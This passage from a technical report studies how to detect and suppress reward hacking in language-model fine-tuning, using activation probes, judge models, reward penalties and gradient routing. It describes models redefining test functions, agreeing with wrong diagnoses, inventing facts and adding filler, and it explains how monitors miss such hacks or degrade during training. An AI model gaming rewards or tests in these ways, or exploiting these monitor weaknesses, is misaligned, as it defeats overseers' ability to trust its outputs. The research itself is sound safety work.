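4. To judge a new response, they averaged the classifiers' probabilities over its tokens and then over the layers, and flagged the response if the average was at least 0.5.

They then tested the monitor on held-out adapters trained on mixtures with 5, 10, 50 or 90 per cent hacking examples. They used GPT-4o's verdicts on the finished answers as the ground truth. The table shows F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

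| Hacking examples in the training data | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

The monitor clearly carried over to new mixtures, but its accuracy is harder to judge because F1 depends on how common hacks are. A monitor that flagged every answer would score 0.90 if 82 per cent of the answers were hacks. If 64 per cent were, it would score 0.784, which is Qwen's score in the last row. The perfect scores in the first row are also hard to interpret, because the usual F1 for detecting hacks is undefined if the ordinary adapter never hacks.

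A more basic problem is that the classifiers learned to tell two adapters apart rather than to recognise hacking. Because the adapters had learned from different datasets, the classifiers could also succeed by picking up some other difference, such as writing style. The average probability rose with the share of hacking examples for all three models, though it levelled off for Qwen. One would expect this pattern if the monitor measured exposure to the dataset, regardless of whether a particular answer was a hack.

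When the models reasoned before answering, the signal was strongest early in the response for Llama and late for Qwen. For Falcon, it rose late in the adapters with few hacking examples and was more evenly spread in the other adapters. A monitor that checked only the first part of a response would therefore work for Llama but not for Qwen.

These models learned to hack by imitating examples of hacking. A policy that discovers filler by optimising q + αd may have quite different activations, and the developer would have no fully hacking adapter to train the monitor on. The developer could build a substitute by training a policy with a very large α until it writes filler. A monitor trained on that policy would probably detect the same kind of filler, but nobody has shown that it would detect other kinds.

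Two related methods come from tasks with checkable answers. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, use gradients instead of activations. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) looks for an internal change that comes before visible hacking. In one experiment, the model sees a programming task and a solution, and must judge whether the solution is correct and whether it would pass an incomplete set of tests. A model that does well on the second question has learned something about the evaluator's flaws, even if it doesn't yet exploit them. A developer could adapt this to a composite reward by asking the model which of two responses a reader would prefer and which one the reward would score higher.

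### How often a flag is right

Suppose that a detector flags 80 per cent of hacked responses and 5 per cent of clean ones. If hacks make up a share p of the responses, the share of flags that are right is

0.80p / (0.80p + 0.05(1 − p))

For 10,000 responses, this gives:

| Share of responses that are hacks | Hacks flagged | Clean responses flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
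| 5% | 400 | 475 | 46% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 30% | 2,400 | 350 | 87% |

The detector is the same in every row. When hacks are rare, nearly all the responses are clean, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false flags than correct ones. For half the flags to be right when 1 per cent of responses are hacks, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.8 per cent.

The precision that a paper reports applies only to samples with a similar share of hacks. For example, if one sample in five was a hack, a detector with a precision of 78.4 per cent and a recall of 81.7 per cent would have a false-alarm rate of 5.6 per cent. If hacks made up only 1 per cent of the samples, the same detector's precision would be about 13 per cent.

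Individual flags can be unreliable and still reveal a trend. If a detector's error rates are known, the developer can estimate the share of hacks as

(share flagged − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05)

If 8 per cent of responses are flagged, about 4 per cent are hacks. With only 500 responses, the standard error of this estimate would be about 1.6 percentage points. The formula also holds only if neither error rate changes during training. If the policy's style shifts and the false-alarm rate rises from 5 to 6 per cent, the estimate goes up by 1.3 points without any new hacking. This is likely to matter most with a diversity term, which is meant to change the style of responses.

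A second detector can check the flagged responses. If it is as accurate as the first and their errors are independent, the share of flags that are correct at a hacking rate of 1 per cent rises from 14 to 72 per cent, but the share of hacks that both detectors catch falls to 64 per cent. Two detectors that both react to unusual text would make many of the same errors, so the second would help much less. A distance test and a stress test are a more promising pair, because one measures how far the model has moved from the initial model and the other measures what earns the reward.

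### When a flag changes the training

A developer can read the flagged responses, or automatically subtract a penalty from the reward of each one. The penalty becomes another term in the composite reward, and its effect depends on its size relative to the other terms.

If a hack raises the reward by g, the detector flags a share D of hacks and a share F of clean responses, and each flag costs P, hacking stops paying when

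P(D − F) > g

Suppose filler raises d by 0.4 at α = 0.5 without lowering q, so that g = 0.2. With D = 0.80 and F = 0.05, the penalty has to be at least 0.27. This minimum doesn't depend on the share of responses that are hacks, so a detector whose flags are mostly wrong can still discourage hacking. Lowering the threshold may even help. If that raised D to 0.95 and F to 0.15, the penalty would work slightly better, although only 6 per cent of flags would be right at a hacking rate of 1 per cent. More good responses would also lose reward.

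Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested penalties of this kind in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on three tasks, with ten runs per setting. In the coding task, the model could redefine the function that tested its code. In the medical chat task, it earned partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In the third task, it wrote short biographies of historical figures for a composite reward made up of the number of facts, the proportion that were true, and a judge's quality rating. It could raise the total by adding invented facts.

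They compared two real monitors with simulated ones. One real monitor was a probe, a small classifier that takes the policy's activations as input, and the other was a judge model with 235 billion parameters. The simulated monitors used the true labels with some flipped at random, so that 90, 70 or 50 per cent were correct.

On the coding task, most runs still ended in reward hacking when either real monitor supplied a penalty. The simulated monitors with 90 and 70 per cent accuracy did as well or better, although the real monitors had been at least as accurate before training. The simulated monitors make errors at random, so no type of hack consistently escapes them.

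The 90 per cent monitor worked because it made the expected reward for hacking lower than that for an honest attempt. A hack earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that ran, and lost 3 if flagged, so its expected reward was 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8. An honest attempt succeeded about 35 per cent of the time and was wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the time, for an expected reward of about 1.25. The two expected rewards are equal at a monitor accuracy of about 82 per cent. With the 70 per cent monitor, hacking still had the higher expected reward, yet that monitor did no worse than the real ones.

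Accuracy before training did not reliably predict which real monitor would work. Four judge models did about equally well on the validation data, but the more capable ones tended to suppress more hacking during training. The model solved 19.4 per cent of problems honestly after training with the best judge, GLM 5.1, compared with 12.7 per cent after training with the original judge. Letting judges reason before giving a verdict helped one and hurt another. Penalising flagged behaviour can make a detector less informative, and in these runs three judges not used in training also lost accuracy.

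Small or infrequent penalties didn't stop the hacking. But when Wong and colleagues used a large penalty, proportional to the monitor's score and with twice the weight of a correct solution, 40 per cent of runs degenerated into almost entirely wrong answers.

Easier problems also reduced hacking, because the model could earn more reward without it. Without a monitor, every run on the hard problems ended in hacking, compared with 60 per cent of runs on the easy ones.

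The biography task is the closest to a composite preference reward, and the probe and the judge performed very differently on it. The probe detected 68 per cent of hacks in its training data but only about 30 per cent of those that appeared as hacking became more common. In the filler example, with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the same drop would raise the penalty needed from 0.32 to 0.80. Wong and colleagues tried a lower threshold, easier prompts, and discarding flagged responses instead of penalising them, but the best version with a probe reduced hacking by only 9 per cent. The original judge didn't reduce hacking at all, while a more capable judge with a lower threshold suppressed it completely.

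That is encouraging, but invented facts are easier to define than useless variety. A judge can check a biography against the information it has about the person, but deciding whether a fifth way of answering a question is useful requires information about what the reader wants.

Miao and colleagues (2025) also used the distance test as a penalty, subtracting each response's Mahalanobis distance, times a weight, from its reward. They compared a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with this penalty to one trained on InfoRM alone. On helpfulness, GPT-4 preferred the penalised model in 28.2 per cent of comparisons and the other in 24.2 per cent, with the rest ties. On harmlessness, the figures were 39.2 and 16.3 per cent. These gains are modest, and they are for a single learned reward. In a composite with a diversity term, the penalty could pull responses back towards the initial model while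 the diversity term pushed them apart, so how much useful variety survived would depend on the balance between the two weights.

### Confining flagged updates to removable parameters

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, use a monitor's verdicts without putting them into the reward. Their method, GRAFT, controls which parameters learn from a flagged response:

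1. Freeze the original model and add two sets of new neurons, the *retain* adapter and the *forget* adapter.
2. Generate responses with both adapters switched on and score them with the ordinary reward.
3. Let unflagged responses update both adapters. Let flagged responses update only the forget adapter, at double strength.
4. Alongside this, train the retain adapter alone on similar tasks where hacking isn't possible.
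5. After training, delete the forget adapter.

The model is free to hack during training, and the developer hopes that what it learns about hacking ends up in the forget adapter, which is later deleted. Step 4 is needed because the model must then work without that adapter.

The main test used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on an arithmetic puzzle whose answer is written as code. The model could cheat in three ways, and the monitor recognised one. With no intervention, the model cheated on most attempts. With a penalty for flagged responses, it still cheated on about 26 per cent, in a way the monitor didn't cover. With GRAFT, it cheated on up to 38 per cent of attempts before the forget adapter was deleted and on almost none afterwards. In a version of the task where cheating was impossible, its solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When the researchers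 ignored the flags, updated both adapters on everything and then deleted one, the model still cheated on about 22 per cent of attempts, so most of the benefit came from using the flags to direct the updates.

GRAFT also limited cheating that the monitor couldn't recognise. Ward and colleagues suggest that a model which already earns full reward through one exploit gains little from finding another. That explanation is less convincing for an additive composite reward, where exploits can add up. For example, a response that already contains one kind of filler may gain more diversity from a second.

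One of their six smaller experiments did have an additive reward. A 135-million-parameter model earned 1 point for a correct answer to a simple question and 0.1 for each use of any of four emphatic words, three of which the monitor recognised. Across the six tasks, GRAFT left less hacking than any other method tested and still improved on the original model, but it often did worse on the intended task than a reward penalty. Without step 4, performance fell to near zero on two tasks and below the original model's on a third.

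Ward and colleagues also applied GRAFT to supervised fine-tuning of a 32-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of coding transcripts. Half of the transcripts contained hacking, and labels identified a fifth of those. When a prompt told the trained model to hack, it hacked on none of the 99 test tasks, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the untrained model. Without that prompt, most methods had low hacking rates, and the differences between methods were unclear. Each method had a single run.

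This experiment is relevant to DPO because it uses a fixed dataset. GRAFT requires a loss that is a sum of one term per training example, and the DPO loss is a sum over pairs. A developer could therefore let suspicious pairs update only the forget adapter instead of discarding them. Ward and colleagues tested GRPO and supervised fine-tuning, so it is unknown whether this would work for DPO.

False alarms are a particular concern because the retain adapter learns nothing from a good response that the monitor flags, so deleting the forget adapter can remove something useful. The forum post *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* notes that two earlier papers on this kind of training varied how many bad examples the labels missed but not how many good examples they wrongly included. A false alarm rate of 5 per cent would do little harm if the errors were random, but if the monitor mostly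 flagged unusual good responses, the developer could delete the variety that the diversity term was meant to create.

Ward and colleagues chose tasks on which penalties were known to fail, and they used simple rules as monitors in their reinforcement learning experiments. GRAFT's advantage over a penalty may therefore be smaller in an ordinary training run.

### What a test on a composite preference reward would need

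None of these studies both trained a policy on a reward model's score plus a diversity term and checked a detector against human labels. The InfoRM studies used learned preference rewards but no auxiliary term. The biography task had a composite reward, but one of its terms measured factual accuracy directly. The remaining figures come mainly from code, puzzles, games and simulated robots, or from models that learned to hack by imitating examples.

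A suitable experiment would train policies on q + αd at several values of α, with both GRPO and DPO. At each checkpoint, people who didn't know the detectors' results would label a random sample of responses as useful variety, filler or neither. The researchers could report the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately for every stage of training. The false-alarm rate on useful variety matters most, because a detector that mistakes it for filler would lead developers to remove the variety they added αd to encourage.

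Such labelling takes a lot of work when hacks are rare. If 1 per cent of responses contain filler, 1,000 labels include about ten examples, and a detection rate of 80 per cent measured on ten examples has a standard error of 13 percentage points. With 10,000 labels, and so about 100 examples, the standard error falls to 4 points. The researchers could save effort by labelling every flagged response and only a random sample of the others, as long as they weight the results to match the original proportions.

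A test of penalties or GRAFT would also need comparison policies, some trained with a smaller α and others with a gate on quality. Both changes are simpler than training a monitor, and either might remove as much filler.
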